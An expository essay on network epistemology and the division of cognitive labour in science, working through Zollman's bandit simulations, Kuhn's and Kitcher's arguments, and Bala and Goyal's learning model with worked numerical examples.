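# Fragmentation as productive exploration in network models of scientific communities

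## What fragmentation means and what is claimed for it

Scientists publish papers, hold conferences and exchange data in the belief that a research community learns faster when its members see more of each other's work. In *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2012) describes a similar and common view about disputes, that opponents who meet and talk through their differences will both reach agreement and end up close to the truth. More contact does help when one person already has a piece of news and the aim is for the rest to hear it quickly. Zollman's later survey chapter, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, points out that no arrangement is better for this than one in which everybody talks to everybody.

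That chapter belongs to network epistemology, the study of how the pattern of contacts in a group affects what its members come to believe. Some models in the field support an opposing claim: on some problems, limiting communication among researchers raises the chance that their community ends with the right answer. The claim goes back to Zollman's 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, which reported simulations in which communities were more likely to settle on the better of two methods when their members saw less of each other's results. The claim is about which answer the community as a whole ends with. It does not imply that a researcher with less data judges better, and it leaves open how long the community takes to reach its answer.

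The claim is restricted to problems where evidence about an option appears only when somebody tries it. A medical researcher with an adequate treatment can keep refining it or test a new one that may turn out better or worse. Using the option that now looks best is called exploitation, and trying options whose value is uncertain is called exploration. The standard model of this choice is the two-armed bandit, named after slang for slot machines, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two machines with uncertain success rates and learns about a machine only by playing it. Suppose the new treatment is better, but its first few trials go badly. If every researcher sees those trials at once, all of them may return to the old treatment, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. If only some researchers see them, the others keep testing the new treatment. Zollman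 notes that this problem disappears when evidence arrives regardless of what anyone chooses.

The worry also differs from the usual one about groupthink. Economists have long studied information cascades, in which people act in turn and see only the choices of those before them. In the version Zollman uses as an illustration, each person privately draws three marbles from a bag and announces whether the bag holds more red or more blue. Someone who hears three people say "red" and then draws two blue marbles and one red does best to say "red" too, so later players never learn about the two blue marbles. The group can go wrong because people share their conclusions but not their evidence. In the bandit models, researchers share all their results honestly, and the community can still go wrong. This claim is more surprising, and more awkward for science, where publishing the data is supposed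 to prevent such failures.

### Four networks of six people

In these models, a network is a set of researchers and the links along which they share results. Its density is the fraction of possible links that exist. Reliability is the probability that the community ends up agreeing on the better option. Modellers estimate it by running a simulation many times and counting the runs that end this way.

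A network of six researchers, A to F, has fifteen possible links, one for each pair. The complete network has all fifteen. In the cycle, the researchers form a ring and each shares results only with their two neighbours, so A shares with B and F. Alternatively, A, B and C could form one triangle and D, E and F another, with a single link between C and D. Removing that link leaves two unconnected triangles.

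| Arrangement | Links | Density | Steps between the two most distant members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 15 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Cycle | 6 | 0.40 | 3 |
| Two triangles, one link | 7 | 0.47 | 3 |
| Two triangles, no link | 6 | 0.40 | no route exists |

If fragmentation means the division of a community into groups that exchange little, only the two pairs of triangles are fragmented. The cycle is sparse, meaning it has few links overall, but it contains no groups, because everyone's position in the ring is the same and there is no natural place to draw a boundary. The triangles joined by one link are modular, meaning they are dense groups with few links between them. The triangles with no link between them are disconnected.

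The cycle and the disconnected triangles have the same density, and each researcher has exactly two colleagues in both. Replacing the links C–D and F–A with C–A and F–D turns the cycle into the triangles. A's findings can eventually affect D in the cycle, by changing what the researchers between them choose to try, but they can never do so in the triangles. Density alone therefore does not determine whether a community is fragmented, so evidence that sparse networks do well is not enough to show that fragmented ones do.

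Modellers have been fairly careful to distinguish thin contact from complete isolation. Zollman suggests limiting information when accuracy matters more than speed, but "without making the network disconnected". In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, a simulation of how AI tools might narrow research, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) link pairs of researchers at random but use only networks in which any two members are connected, directly or through others. A defence of complete isolation would therefore need support from elsewhere.

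Contact can also be infrequent. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, list sparse networks and slow or intermittent interaction as separate ways of keeping a group's solutions varied. If the members of two triangles all meet once a year, they form a complete network on that day and a disconnected one for the rest of the year, a change that a drawing of who knows whom would not show.

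### Missing links and schools of thought

Outside the network models, a "fragmented" discipline usually means one that has split into rival schools. Balietti, Mäs and Helbing (2015) use the word in this sense in *On Disciplinary Fragmentation and Scientific Progress*. They place the views of simulated scientists on a plane of possible answers and measure fragmentation by counting the clusters. Scientists in their model influence each other only when their views lie within a set distance, so a split in opinion tends to cut contact between the schools as well.

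In general, how much researchers communicate and how much they agree can vary separately. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulate a dispute between the oxygen theory of combustion and the older theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. Each agent considers both theories, with a set of expectations under each and a weight for how strongly it favours one over the other. Half the agents observe how much gas a burning material takes up, and half observe how its mass changes. The two groups can repeatedly exchange their expectations under each theory and still favour opposite theories, provided they don't share their weights. Conversely, researchers who never speak may agree on everything because they learned from the same textbook.

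An observer cannot tell how well connected a field is from how much its members disagree. Proponents of limited communication hope that missing links will produce a variety of opinions, but there may be other ways to produce it. Smaldino and colleagues include several that leave the links unchanged, such as reluctance to adopt another person's solution unless it is substantially better than one's own.

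### Three claims

People who praise fragmentation may mean that fragmented communities try more options, that they choose better among the options they have tried, or that they have a better result by a given date. These claims are easy to confuse, but one can be true of a community when the others are false.

Smaldino and colleagues define diversity as the variation among the solutions a group is considering at a given moment. A group can therefore have "more options" in two ways, by increasing that variation or by maintaining it for longer. A two-armed bandit has only two options, so once a community is testing both, it can only keep testing them for longer. Other models treat each possible approach as a point on a landscape and its quality as the height at that point. In these models, separated groups might also find approaches that nobody in a single large group would have tried.

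Choosing well among options requires somebody to compare them, and that requires contact between researchers. Suppose the two disconnected triangles have each settled on a treatment, with A, B and C using the old one and D, E and F using the new and better one. Both treatments are tried continuously, so the community could hardly do more to explore its options. But no researcher sees both sets of results, so the community never chooses between the treatments, and the one a patient receives depends on which group the doctor belongs to. By the definition of reliability this is a failure, although half the researchers are right. If the link between C and D is restored, results that could persuade the first triangle to switch begin to cross, but so do results that could, through bad luck, persuade the second triangle to abandon the better treatment. The link helps the community choose but puts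 at risk the variety it has to choose from. Much of the argument about fragmentation is about how to balance these two effects.

Reliability also does not account for deadlines, since a community scores the same whether it agrees on the better option after ten rounds of experiments or ten thousand. Smaldino and colleagues, who make a general case for prolonging diversity, accept that the mechanisms they review improve the final solution but take extra time. Even if they are right, one could still expect the tightly connected community to be ahead when a decision is due, which is often the comparison that matters to a funder or a government.

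### Which diversity, and for how long

In these claims, diversity means differences in what researchers believe and try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) separates theoretical diversity (the pursuit of rival theories) from cognitive diversity (differences in background beliefs, reasoning styles and research strategies) and social diversity (differences in moral and political values or in gender, race and other demographic traits). Fazelpour and colleagues borrow a related distinction from Messeri and Crockett, who worry about a "monoculture of knowers", in which researchers share a standpoint, and a "monoculture of knowing", in which they all work in the same way. Many philosophers hold that demographic variety encourages variety of ideas, and some social psychologists think it helps even when it does not produce such variety,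 for instance by making people less ready to trust one another without good reason. Zollman calls the relationship complicated and sets it aside. Findings about one kind of diversity do not automatically apply to the other, since a demographically mixed group can all pursue one theory and six graduates of the same department can pursue six.

Specialisation can also be mistaken for diversity. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026), a simulation of social learning among scientists, measures diversity of theories only among scientists who work on the same phenomena, since people who study different things will need different theories. A cardiologist and a geologist who never talk can't be used to test whether separation helps, because they have no common question on which one could be right and the other wrong.

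Transient diversity is disagreement that lasts long enough for researchers to test the options and then gives way to agreement. Smaldino and colleagues credit Zollman with introducing the idea to the study of collective problem solving. On this view, disagreement is a means of testing the options, and a community that kept dividing its effort for decades after the evidence had become decisive would be wasting effort.

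The philosopher Paul Feyerabend wanted more than this. As Hallgren and colleagues present his argument, many faults in an accepted theory become visible only when somebody compares it with an incompatible rival. Researchers who consider only one theory will therefore overlook its anomalies, so scientists should develop rival theories and keep working on them. Hallgren and colleagues contrast this with theoretical monism, in which a community works within a single theory until the evidence forces it to give that theory up, as in what the historian Thomas Kuhn called normal science. Measuring reliability cannot settle the dispute, because agreement counts as success on that measure, while by Feyerabend's standard a community that agrees completely has lost one of its means of finding errors. Wanting lasting diversity doesn't by itself justify isolation either, because two disconnected groups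 may preserve rival theories indefinitely without exposing any anomalies, unless somebody knows both theories well enough to compare them.

The question arises for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because the field is young and its several frameworks engage little with each other. A framework is a research group's shared account of what the problem is, which methods address it and what counts as progress. This separation could be useful exploration, or it could be what Balietti and colleagues, following Kuhn, associate with an immature science, in which opposing schools coexist and the lack of shared fundamentals holds back collective progress.

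## Arguments for spreading researchers across rival theories

Kuhn treated rival schools as a mark of an immature science, but he also held that a mature science needs its members to disagree for a time when a serious new theory appears. New theories tend to have faults at first. Like a new treatment whose first trials go badly, they need somebody to work on them while they still look worse than their rivals.

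Philosophers call the distribution of a community's researchers over rival theories or methods the division of cognitive labour. The main arguments for spreading researchers out are older than Zollman's network models and do not depend on who communicates with whom. Kuhn thought honest differences of judgement would spread researchers out. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens thought competition for credit could do so even if everyone judged the theories the same way.

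### Five criteria and no formula

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), Kuhn names five characteristics of a good theory. An accurate theory has consequences that agree with existing experiments and observations. A consistent theory contradicts neither itself nor the accepted theories of neighbouring subjects. A theory with broad scope explains far more than the observations that prompted it, a simple theory brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look unrelated, and a fruitful theory leads to new findings. Kuhn considered this list uncontroversial, but argued that scientists who accept all five criteria can still reach different verdicts because each criterion is imprecise and the criteria often conflict.

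The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which phlogiston theorists had scarcely tried to do. But the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble each other much more than their ores do. To choose the more accurate theory, a chemist first had to decide which of these facts mattered more. In astronomy, Ptolemy's system had the advantage of consistency, because its stationary earth fitted the accepted explanation of how stones fall and water pumps work. Copernicus's system was simpler only in the number of circles it needed to explain the planets' general behaviour (one per planet instead of two). Calculating a planet's position on a given night took about the same work under either system. Accuracy did not settle the matter at first, because the Copernican system became more accurate than Ptolemy's only when Kepler drastically revised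 it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Kuhn points out that nobody would have made those improvements without some other reason to prefer a moving earth.

Kuhn concludes that variation in judgement protects the community. Some scientists develop the new theory while others defend the old one, so the community learns what each theory can do before it commits. A precise formula for choosing theories would remove this protection, because everyone who followed it would make the same choice at the same time. D'Agostino (2005), in *Kuhn's Risk-Spreading Argument and the Organization of Scientific Communities*, traces the argument to the postscript Kuhn added to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1970. D'Agostino considers it one of Kuhn's most profound arguments and regrets that others have neglected it.

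A small calculation shows the mechanism. Suppose that theory X scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.4 for simplicity, while theory Y scores 0.5 and 0.8, and that scientists care about nothing else. A scientist who gives accuracy a weight of w and simplicity the remaining 1 − w values the theories as follows:

- X: 0.8w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.4w
- Y: 0.5w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.3w

X scores higher than Y when 0.7w is greater than 0.4, so a scientist chooses X if their weight on accuracy, w, is above 0.57. If the scientists' weights are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8, 46% choose X and the rest choose Y. If further work on X then raises its accuracy to 1.0, the threshold falls to 0.44 and 71% choose X. A quarter of the community has switched to X, but a substantial minority, 29%, still works on Y.

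If everyone has the same weight of 0.55, they all choose Y at the start, by 0.635 to 0.62, and nobody does the work that would improve X. If an improvement comes from elsewhere, they all switch as soon as X's accuracy passes 0.83. Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) opens with a similar fable. Just before noon on 23 April 1787, the evidence favours the phlogiston theory over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49. At noon, an experiment by Lavoisier reverses the figures, and every rational chemist changes sides as soon as the news arrives. Kitcher calls this a badly run community, since such finely balanced evidence is a poor reason to move the whole workforce.

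### Whether differing weights do the job

Kuhn's argument works only if scientists' judgements differ enough to lead them to different theories, and the calculation shows that this condition could easily fail. If the weights on accuracy ran from 0.6 to 0.9, scientists would disagree about its importance but all choose X. If Y's simplicity fell to 0.3, Y would be worse than X on both criteria, so no set of weights would keep anybody working on it. Yet this may be when a community most needs a few dissenters. Kitcher gives the example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, there seemed to be a rigorous proof that moving continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it even if du Toit's choice was unreasonable. Differing weights cannot explain why it would be reasonable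 for anyone to stay with a theory that is worse on every criterion.

The size of the split, 46%, is also accidental, because it depends on how much these scientists care about accuracy and not on how many people X needs or how likely X is to succeed.

In *Risk and diversification in theory choice*, Rueger (1996) asks how it can be rational to work on a theory that does not yet meet the standards for a good one, and how a community can have diverse approaches if each member rationally works on the best theory. Kuhn and Kitcher take these problems to show that the community matters as well as the individual. Rueger instead solves them by considering the cognitive risk of choosing a theory. If researchers differ in how much risk they accept, two who score the theories and weight the criteria identically can still choose differently, because the cautious one prefers dependable, modest results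 while the bold one prefers a theory that would explain far more if it worked. Differences in risk tolerance are more useful for diversity than differences in taste for simplicity, because a new theory is usually the riskier choice. The field must still contain both kinds of researcher, since in a field that hired only cautious researchers, everyone would work on the old theory.

For the diversity to be transient, the differences must also allow eventual agreement. In the example, a scientist who gives accuracy a weight of only 0.3 values Y at 0.71, and would value X at only 0.58 even if X were perfectly accurate. Experiments that bear on accuracy alone therefore cannot bring the whole community together. X's simplicity would also have to rise, to about 0.59, before the last supporters of Y changed their minds. Agreement thus depends on the better theory improving in the respects its opponents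 care about, which may not happen. According to *The structure of scientific controversies*, an article on Kuhn's social epistemology, Kuhn did not expect the criteria to produce agreement by themselves. He used criteria such as accuracy and consistency to explain the individual's choice, and a separate series of social mechanisms to explain how consensus forms.

Samir Okasha raised a more basic doubt about shared criteria in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*. He treated each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories, and applied the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining several rankings into one can meet a short list of seemingly reasonable conditions. Suppose the order from best to worst is X, Y, Z for accuracy, Y, Z, X for simplicity and Z, X, Y for scope. Two of the three criteria then favour X over Y, two favour Y over Z, and two favour Z over X, so a majority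 vote among the criteria cannot pick a best theory. Marcoci and Nguyen explain in *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* that Okasha's result threatens Kuhn's view because it implies that shared criteria cannot determine the choice of theory at all, whereas Kuhn had said only that they do not fully determine it. Their reply draws on the subjective elements that Kuhn himself included in theory choice.

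The theorem does not apply to the calculation with X and Y, partly because it covers only cases with three or more options, but mainly because the scientists in the calculation have more information than rankings. They know how much more accurate X is and can weigh that against how much simpler Y is. Different weights can spread a community across theories in the way Kuhn describes only if such comparisons make sense, and Kuhn's own doctrine of incommensurability casts doubt on that.

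Scientists may not be entitled to differ about the weights they give these criteria. John Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, objects to calling the criteria "values" because the word suggests that scientists choose them freely, as people may legitimately hold opposing values. If the weight that simplicity deserves in chemistry is a matter of fact, then at most one weight is right, and the disagreement that protects Kuhn's community depends on some members being wrong. The protection would still have some value, but a community that trained its members better might lose it.

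### The best split when everyone agrees

Kitcher supposes that everyone agrees which theory or method is better, and asks how a "philosopher-monarch" who controlled the whole scientific workforce would assign it. All scientists could believe the better-supported theory while some of them pursued the other. But Kitcher argues that a person who cares only about holding true beliefs has no reason to spend years on an idea that is probably false. That person has a reason to do so only as a member of a community, which may benefit from the work however it turns out.

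Philip Kitcher's main example in "The Division of Cognitive Labor" is a very important molecule whose structure chemists want to know. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual the better chance of success, so everyone uses it, and the structure remains unsolved.

To find the best assignment, Kitcher gives each method a return function, which is the probability that the method delivers the answer when n people use it. One version is p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the method's intrinsic promise, the probability of success if it had unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly effort pays off. The first few people add a lot and later ones add less and less. For simplicity Kitcher assumes that the two methods never both succeed, so the community's chance is the sum of the two. With N researchers, the best number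 to put on the better method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k,

and some division of the workforce is best whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. Splitting is therefore attractive when the community is large, when effort pays off quickly, or when the methods are close in promise. Take ten researchers, k = 1/2, and methods with promise 0.6 and 0.3. The formula gives 5.7, and assigning six people to the better method and four to the other raises the community's chance from 0.596 to 0.830.

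That gain is so large because, by assumption, the second method works only when the first fails. Kitcher says that dropping this assumption makes the algebra longer but leads to qualitatively similar conclusions. This is true if the methods succeed independently of each other, but not for every way in which their successes might be related.

### Why the methods must fail separately

Suppose ten researchers are divided between methods A and B, and the community succeeds if either method does. Method A succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − e^(−n/2)) when n researchers work on it, and method B with probability 0.4(1 − e^(−n/2)) when n work on it. The upper limits of these probabilities, 0.8 and 0.4, add up to more than 1, so when each method has enough researchers, both must sometimes succeed. The community's chance of success depends on how often that happens. The table compares independent methods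 with a case in which B can succeed only when A does.

| People on A | People on B | Chance of success, independent methods | Chance of success, B succeeds only when A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.824 | 0.791 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.845 | 0.776 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.832 | 0.734 |

When the methods are independent, the best split is seven researchers on A and three on B. The first person on A adds 0.315 to its chance of success and the tenth adds less than 0.004, so moving three people to B lowers A's chance only from 0.795 to 0.776. A then fails 22.4% of the time, and B, with three people, succeeds in 31.1% of those cases. The community therefore succeeds through B alone about 7% of the time, which far outweighs the loss of 1.9 percentage points from A.

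If B can succeed only when A does, it can't help when A fails. The community has then given up 1.9% for nothing, so every researcher assigned to B leaves the community worse off, even though B has a 31% chance of success.

Dividing researchers between two methods can improve a community's chance of success even if the methods' outcomes are not fully independent. Assigning seven researchers to method A and three to method B is better than assigning all ten to A as long as B succeeds where A fails in more than about 2% of all cases. This condition is met unless 94% or more of B's successes come in cases where A would also have succeeded. Knowing how many methods a field uses and how promising each looks is not enough to tell whether the field meets this condition. In Kitcher's example, crystallography might fail because the molecule does not form good crystals, which would not hinder someone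 building models. But both methods would fail if both groups relied on the same wrong figure for the molecule's composition. A community that divides its effort among methods that tend to fail in the same circumstances has less protection than it appears to have.

Economists noticed before Kitcher that it matters whether projects' chances of success are correlated. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) criticize earlier work on parallel research for assuming that risks were independent or, in one case, perfectly correlated. They compare a society's research projects to an investor's portfolio, except that society usually benefits only from the best result because, independent confirmation aside, making the same discovery twice adds nothing. They also point out that in basic research there is sometimes only one right way to solve a problem, and nobody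 knows in advance which it is. One project's failure then makes another's success more likely, as in Kitcher's simplified case, and spreading researchers out is especially valuable.

### Credit as a reason to leave the crowd

Kitcher's more surprising claim is that the three people a monarch could order to work on B might choose it out of selfishness. He imagines chemists who want only the prize for finding the structure, and assumes that if a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of winning. Each chemist's chance is then the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. This chance falls as more people use the method, so at some point the less promising method offers better odds. For return functions of the kind used above, if k is large and the second method is not too unpromising, the prize-seekers settle with about p₁/(p₁ + p₂) of them using the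 better method. When the two methods are close in promise, this division is nearly as good as the one the monarch would choose.

Kitcher's rule has the same effect in the example with ten researchers, provided that each successful method brings its own prize. With seven researchers on method A and three on method B, someone on A has a 0.111 chance of winning a prize, which would fall to 0.086 if they moved to B. Someone on B has a 0.104 chance, which would fall to 0.098 if they moved to A. Nobody gains by moving, so the community keeps its best split even though no one aimed for it.

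The result is less good if there is a single prize and both methods can succeed. Suppose a coin toss decides which group was first when both do. The people on B now lose the prize in half of the cases where both methods succeed, and A succeeds in most of the cases where B does. Two of the three people on B would do better to join A, so the community settles with nine people on A and one on B. Its chance of success is then 0.824, which is higher than the 0.795 it would have with everybody on A but lower than the 0.845 it could have had.

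Dasgupta and Maskin find a bias in this direction in a more general model. Two research teams each choose a project from a range, and the closer their choices, the more strongly their results are correlated. Unusual projects cost more, society benefits from the better of the two results, and the team with the better result takes the whole reward. A team that moves away from its rival benefits society by making it more likely that one team succeeds when the other fails. But part of that benefit goes to the rival, which now wins more often when the first team fails, and the first team ignores this when it chooses. The teams therefore choose projects that are too alike, and Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that academics "work on projects which are far too similar". The teams have some reason to differ, and if unusual projects cost no more than ordinary ones, risk-neutral teams in this model would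 move as far apart as possible. The result is therefore compatible with Kitcher's claim that competition spreads researchers out, but it suggests that competition will often spread them too little.

Kitcher himself finds that ambition can fail to spread researchers across methods when a method is useless until enough people work on it. One researcher who switches to such a method achieves nothing, so in a large community everyone seeking the prize may stay with the popular one. His remedy is the laboratory, because its director can move several people at once. This is a reason to organise researchers in groups, but the groups need not be isolated, since a team can change methods and still read other teams' papers.

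### The priority rule

The nearest thing to Kitcher's prize in real science is the priority rule, the custom of crediting whoever makes a discovery first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, tries to explain why the rule gives nothing to competitors, however close they came. As Rubin and Schneider (2021) summarise Strevens's definition in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, scientists are rewarded only for what they achieve, regardless of effort or talent, and only the first discovery counts as an achievement.

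Strevens argues that a reward scheme serves to distribute resources among research programmes, and that the priority rule does this especially efficiently where a second success brings society little extra benefit. If scientists earned the same credit for hard work in any programme, they would have no particular reason to leave a crowded one. Under the priority rule, they weigh a programme's chance of success against the credit they can expect if it succeeds, so more of them, but not all, join the promising programmes.

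The argument assumes that credit goes to the person who earned it. Rubin and Schneider simulate what happens when two scientists independently make the same discovery and the news spreads through a network. Each of the other scientists credits whichever discoverer they hear about first, and a discoverer credited by two-thirds of the community wins the prestige. In networks of 100 people, older and better-connected scientists won more often because news of their work travelled faster. Rubin and Schneider then added a second group that had at first been rare in the field. When one member of each group made the same discovery, the scientist from the established group won 42.3% of the contests and lost 16.7%, with the rest tied, although the two groups were equally able. Scientists who expect to be overlooked therefore face different odds from those Strevens assumed, and Rubin and Schneider argue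 that this can make the division of labour less than optimal.

The rule is also milder in practice than in the models. Kellogg Insight (2025) describes a study in which the economists Hill and Stein examined more than 1,600 races to publish in the Protein Data Bank, an archive of molecular structures, between 1999 and 2017. Papers that came second received 21% fewer citations over five years and were almost 20% less likely to appear in a leading journal, but they were only 2.6% less likely to be published at all. This way of sharing credit falls between a single prize and a separate prize for each success. In the example with ten researchers, it would make people less reluctant to work on B than they are under the coin toss. But the study concerns teams racing to the same result, so it is weak evidence about how scientists choose between rival theories.

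Another difficulty is that the prize-seekers have to know a lot. To see that B offers better odds, a chemist must know how many people are using each method and how likely each method is to succeed with that number. Kitcher defends this as an idealisation of ordinary judgements, such as the sense that too many people are working on something. On the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* project page, Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models and found qualitatively different behaviour. They conclude that the models are not robust enough to show that the priority rule secures the best division of labour. The claim that competition gives some people a reason to leave a crowded field is less vulnerable to this criticism because it requires less precision.

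### Divided work and shared results

These arguments justify dividing a community's effort, which does not require the groups to stop communicating. In the example based on Kuhn, all the scientists agree on both theories' scores. They have read the same papers and differ only in the conclusions they draw, and a quarter of them switch theories because they learn that X has become more accurate.

Kitcher's prize-seekers depend on communication even more. He considers a researcher who must choose a method without knowing what anyone else is doing, and who therefore does best to pick the one that gives a lone worker the better chance. With the figures above, one person has a chance of 0.315 on A and 0.157 on B, so ten isolated researchers would all choose A, producing the concentration that a division of labour is supposed to prevent.

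Communication matters again when the results come in. Kitcher assumes that chemists can recognise the right structure once somebody proposes it, so the group on B needs only to announce its success. Choosing between theories takes more. In Kitcher's model of that choice, two theories both face anomalies, and a community that has divided its effort can settle the matter only if one theory overcomes its anomalies while the other, after a fair chance, does not. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that each theory is true, p the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems if enough people work on it, u₁ the value of having had everyone on the true theory from the start, and u₂ the smaller value of settling the matter after a split. Having everyone on the false theory costs as much as having everyone on the true one gains. Splitting is then better when

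pu₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, p is 0.6, and u₂ is half of u₁. The left side is then 0.3u₁ and the right side is 0.1u₁, so the community should split. But the community gets u₂ only if its members can see that one theory has succeeded and the other has failed, and disconnected groups cannot see this.

Kitcher's calculations give the chance that a method succeeds with seven or three people working on it, but they do not cover what happens when early results arrive and people reconsider. Three researchers on B who have a bad first year and hear that the seven on A are doing well may abandon B before it has been adequately tested. Something has to keep them on B, such as a taste for simplicity, the hope of a prize with fewer competitors, or a funder who pays for three people to work on it for a fixed term. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient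 Diversity in Science*, count coordination by funding bodies among the more promising ways of keeping a community's approaches varied. Limited communication, as in Zollman's simulations, can also maintain the split.

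## Simulations in which less communication makes a community more reliable

Kitcher's prize-seekers stay with a method they think less promising because fewer others are working on it. Zollman looked for a way to keep two methods in use when every researcher works on whichever one seems better, and proposed limiting who hears about whose results. His proposal builds on a model from economics. In *Learning from Neighbours*, Bala and Goyal (1998) studied people who repeatedly choose between options and learn from their own experience and their neighbours', as farmers do when a new crop becomes available.

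### How the evidence can run out

Bala and Goyal's *Learning from Neighbors* (1996), the working paper behind that article, contains a simple case. A farmer can plant an old seed, which succeeds in half of all seasons, or a new one. The new seed succeeds with probability π if it is good and 1 − π if it is bad, where π is known and above one half. If π = 0.6, the new seed succeeds in either 60% or 40% of seasons, and the farmer does not know which.

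Each season, every farmer first plants the seed that looks better to them, choosing the new one if their belief that it is good is above 0.5. Farmers then see their own and their neighbours' harvests, and know which seed produced each. Finally, they revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that the new seed is good divided by the probability that it is bad. Each success with the new seed multiplies the odds by π/(1 − π), which is 1.5 here, and each failure divides them by the same number. A farmer with a belief of 0.55 has odds of 1.22. A single failure cuts the odds to 0.81, a belief of 0.45, and the farmer goes back to the old seed.

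Harvests from the old seed don't change anyone's beliefs, because that seed succeeds half the time whether the new one is good or bad. If every farmer's belief is below 0.5 at the same time, nobody plants the new seed, so no more evidence about it arrives and beliefs never change again. Wrongly favoring a bad new seed is a mistake that corrects itself, because farmers who plant it keep producing evidence against it.

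These farmers are rational only up to a point. They do not consider that a neighbour may have switched seeds because of harvests they have not seen. They also never plant the seed that looks worse just to learn about it. Bala and Goyal made both assumptions partly to keep the mathematics manageable, but the trap depends on the second. If somebody always planted a small plot with the less promising seed, evidence about it would keep coming in. Zollman explains in his survey chapter that people may not do this voluntarily, because whoever explores has to use an option that is probably worse, while the whole group benefits from what they learn.

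Bala and Goyal prove that in a connected society, where information can pass from anyone to anyone else through intermediaries, all members end up with the same long-run payoff, because a farmer who could see a neighbour doing permanently better would eventually copy that neighbour. So if the seeds differ in quality, everyone ends up planting the same one. In a finite society, there is always some chance that it is the worse one. Even the most optimistic member would give up on the better seed after enough failures in a row, and there is some chance, however small, that everyone has such a run at once. Bala and Goyal therefore asked what happens in an infinite society.

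### Five farmers whom everyone can see

In Bala and Goyal's example, infinitely many farmers live along a road, and each sees only the farms on either side. The new seed is good, and every farmer starts out mildly optimistic about it, with a belief above 0.5 and below 1/(1 + p²), where p is (1 − π)/π. With π = 0.6, the upper limit is 0.69. Everyone therefore plants the new seed in the first season.

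Now suppose that everyone can also see the same five farms, which belong to what Bala and Goyal call the royal family. All five have a bad first season with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If they do, every other farmer sees these five failures and at most three successes, one from their own farm and two from next door. The failures outnumber the successes by at least two, which divides the odds by at least 2.25 and pushes every belief in the starting range below 0.5. Everyone plants the old seed from the second season on. Infinitely many farmers have had a good harvest from the new seed, but no one has seen enough of those harvests to outweigh the five bad ones.

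Without the royal family, the society settles on the better seed with certainty. The proof relies on farmers who never become discouraged. With π = 0.6, there is a one in three chance that a farm's successes with the new seed never fall behind its failures. The chance that this holds for three neighbouring farms is 1 in 27, and if it does, the farmer in the middle plants the new seed for ever. Farmers three places apart see different farms, so their luck is independent. Among a hundred such farmers, the probability that none has this luck is (26/27)¹⁰⁰, or about 2%, and it approaches zero as the number of farmers grows. One persistent farmer is enough, because in a connected society everyone else eventually does equally well.

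This argument fails with the royal family because any two farmers now observe five of the same farms, and one bad season on those farms can discourage everyone at once. Dividing researchers between two methods protects a community only if the methods can fail separately. Likewise, having many people judge a single method protects the community here only if their judgments can go wrong separately.

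Bala and Goyal found two conditions under which a society can learn despite a royal family. In the first, starting beliefs vary so widely that somebody is confident enough to carry on however badly the royal farms do. In the second, a single harvest can be good enough to outweigh any given amount of bad news, and enough farmers have no neighbours in common apart from the royal family.

Agents who take the future into account can fail to learn, just as short-sighted farmers can. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) built a royal-family network for such strategic agents, who also learn from one another's choices. Each agent observes at most a fixed number of others, and everyone can influence everyone else indirectly. The society can still fail to learn if there is a limit to how strong anyone's private information can be.

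### Two unlucky results

Zollman applied Bala and Goyal's model to science. In a small example, four medical researchers, A to D, compare a new treatment with a well-understood old one. They assign probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 to the new treatment being better, so A and B use the old treatment while C and D test the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but C and D each get a discouraging result, which has probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Each such result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by two-thirds.

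If all four share their results, even D's belief falls below 0.5, and they all use the old treatment from then on, even though the new one is better. The probability of two such results in the first round is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so this is not a rare event. If D had known only its own result, D's belief would have been 0.564 (the preprint has 0.5621, apparently a slip), and D would have tested the new treatment again.

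We can extend the example by placing the four in a ring in the order A, C, B, D, so that C and D are not neighbours.

| Researcher | Belief at the start | After everyone shares | After sharing in the ring A, C, B, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

D now continues alone. If the next result is also discouraging, D gives up and the treatment is lost. But if D's encouraging results outnumber the discouraging ones by three before D gives up, B's belief rises to 0.59 and B starts testing the new treatment too. B's results then reach C, who cannot see D's. D has about a 42% chance of persuading B this way, compared with zero when everyone shares everything.

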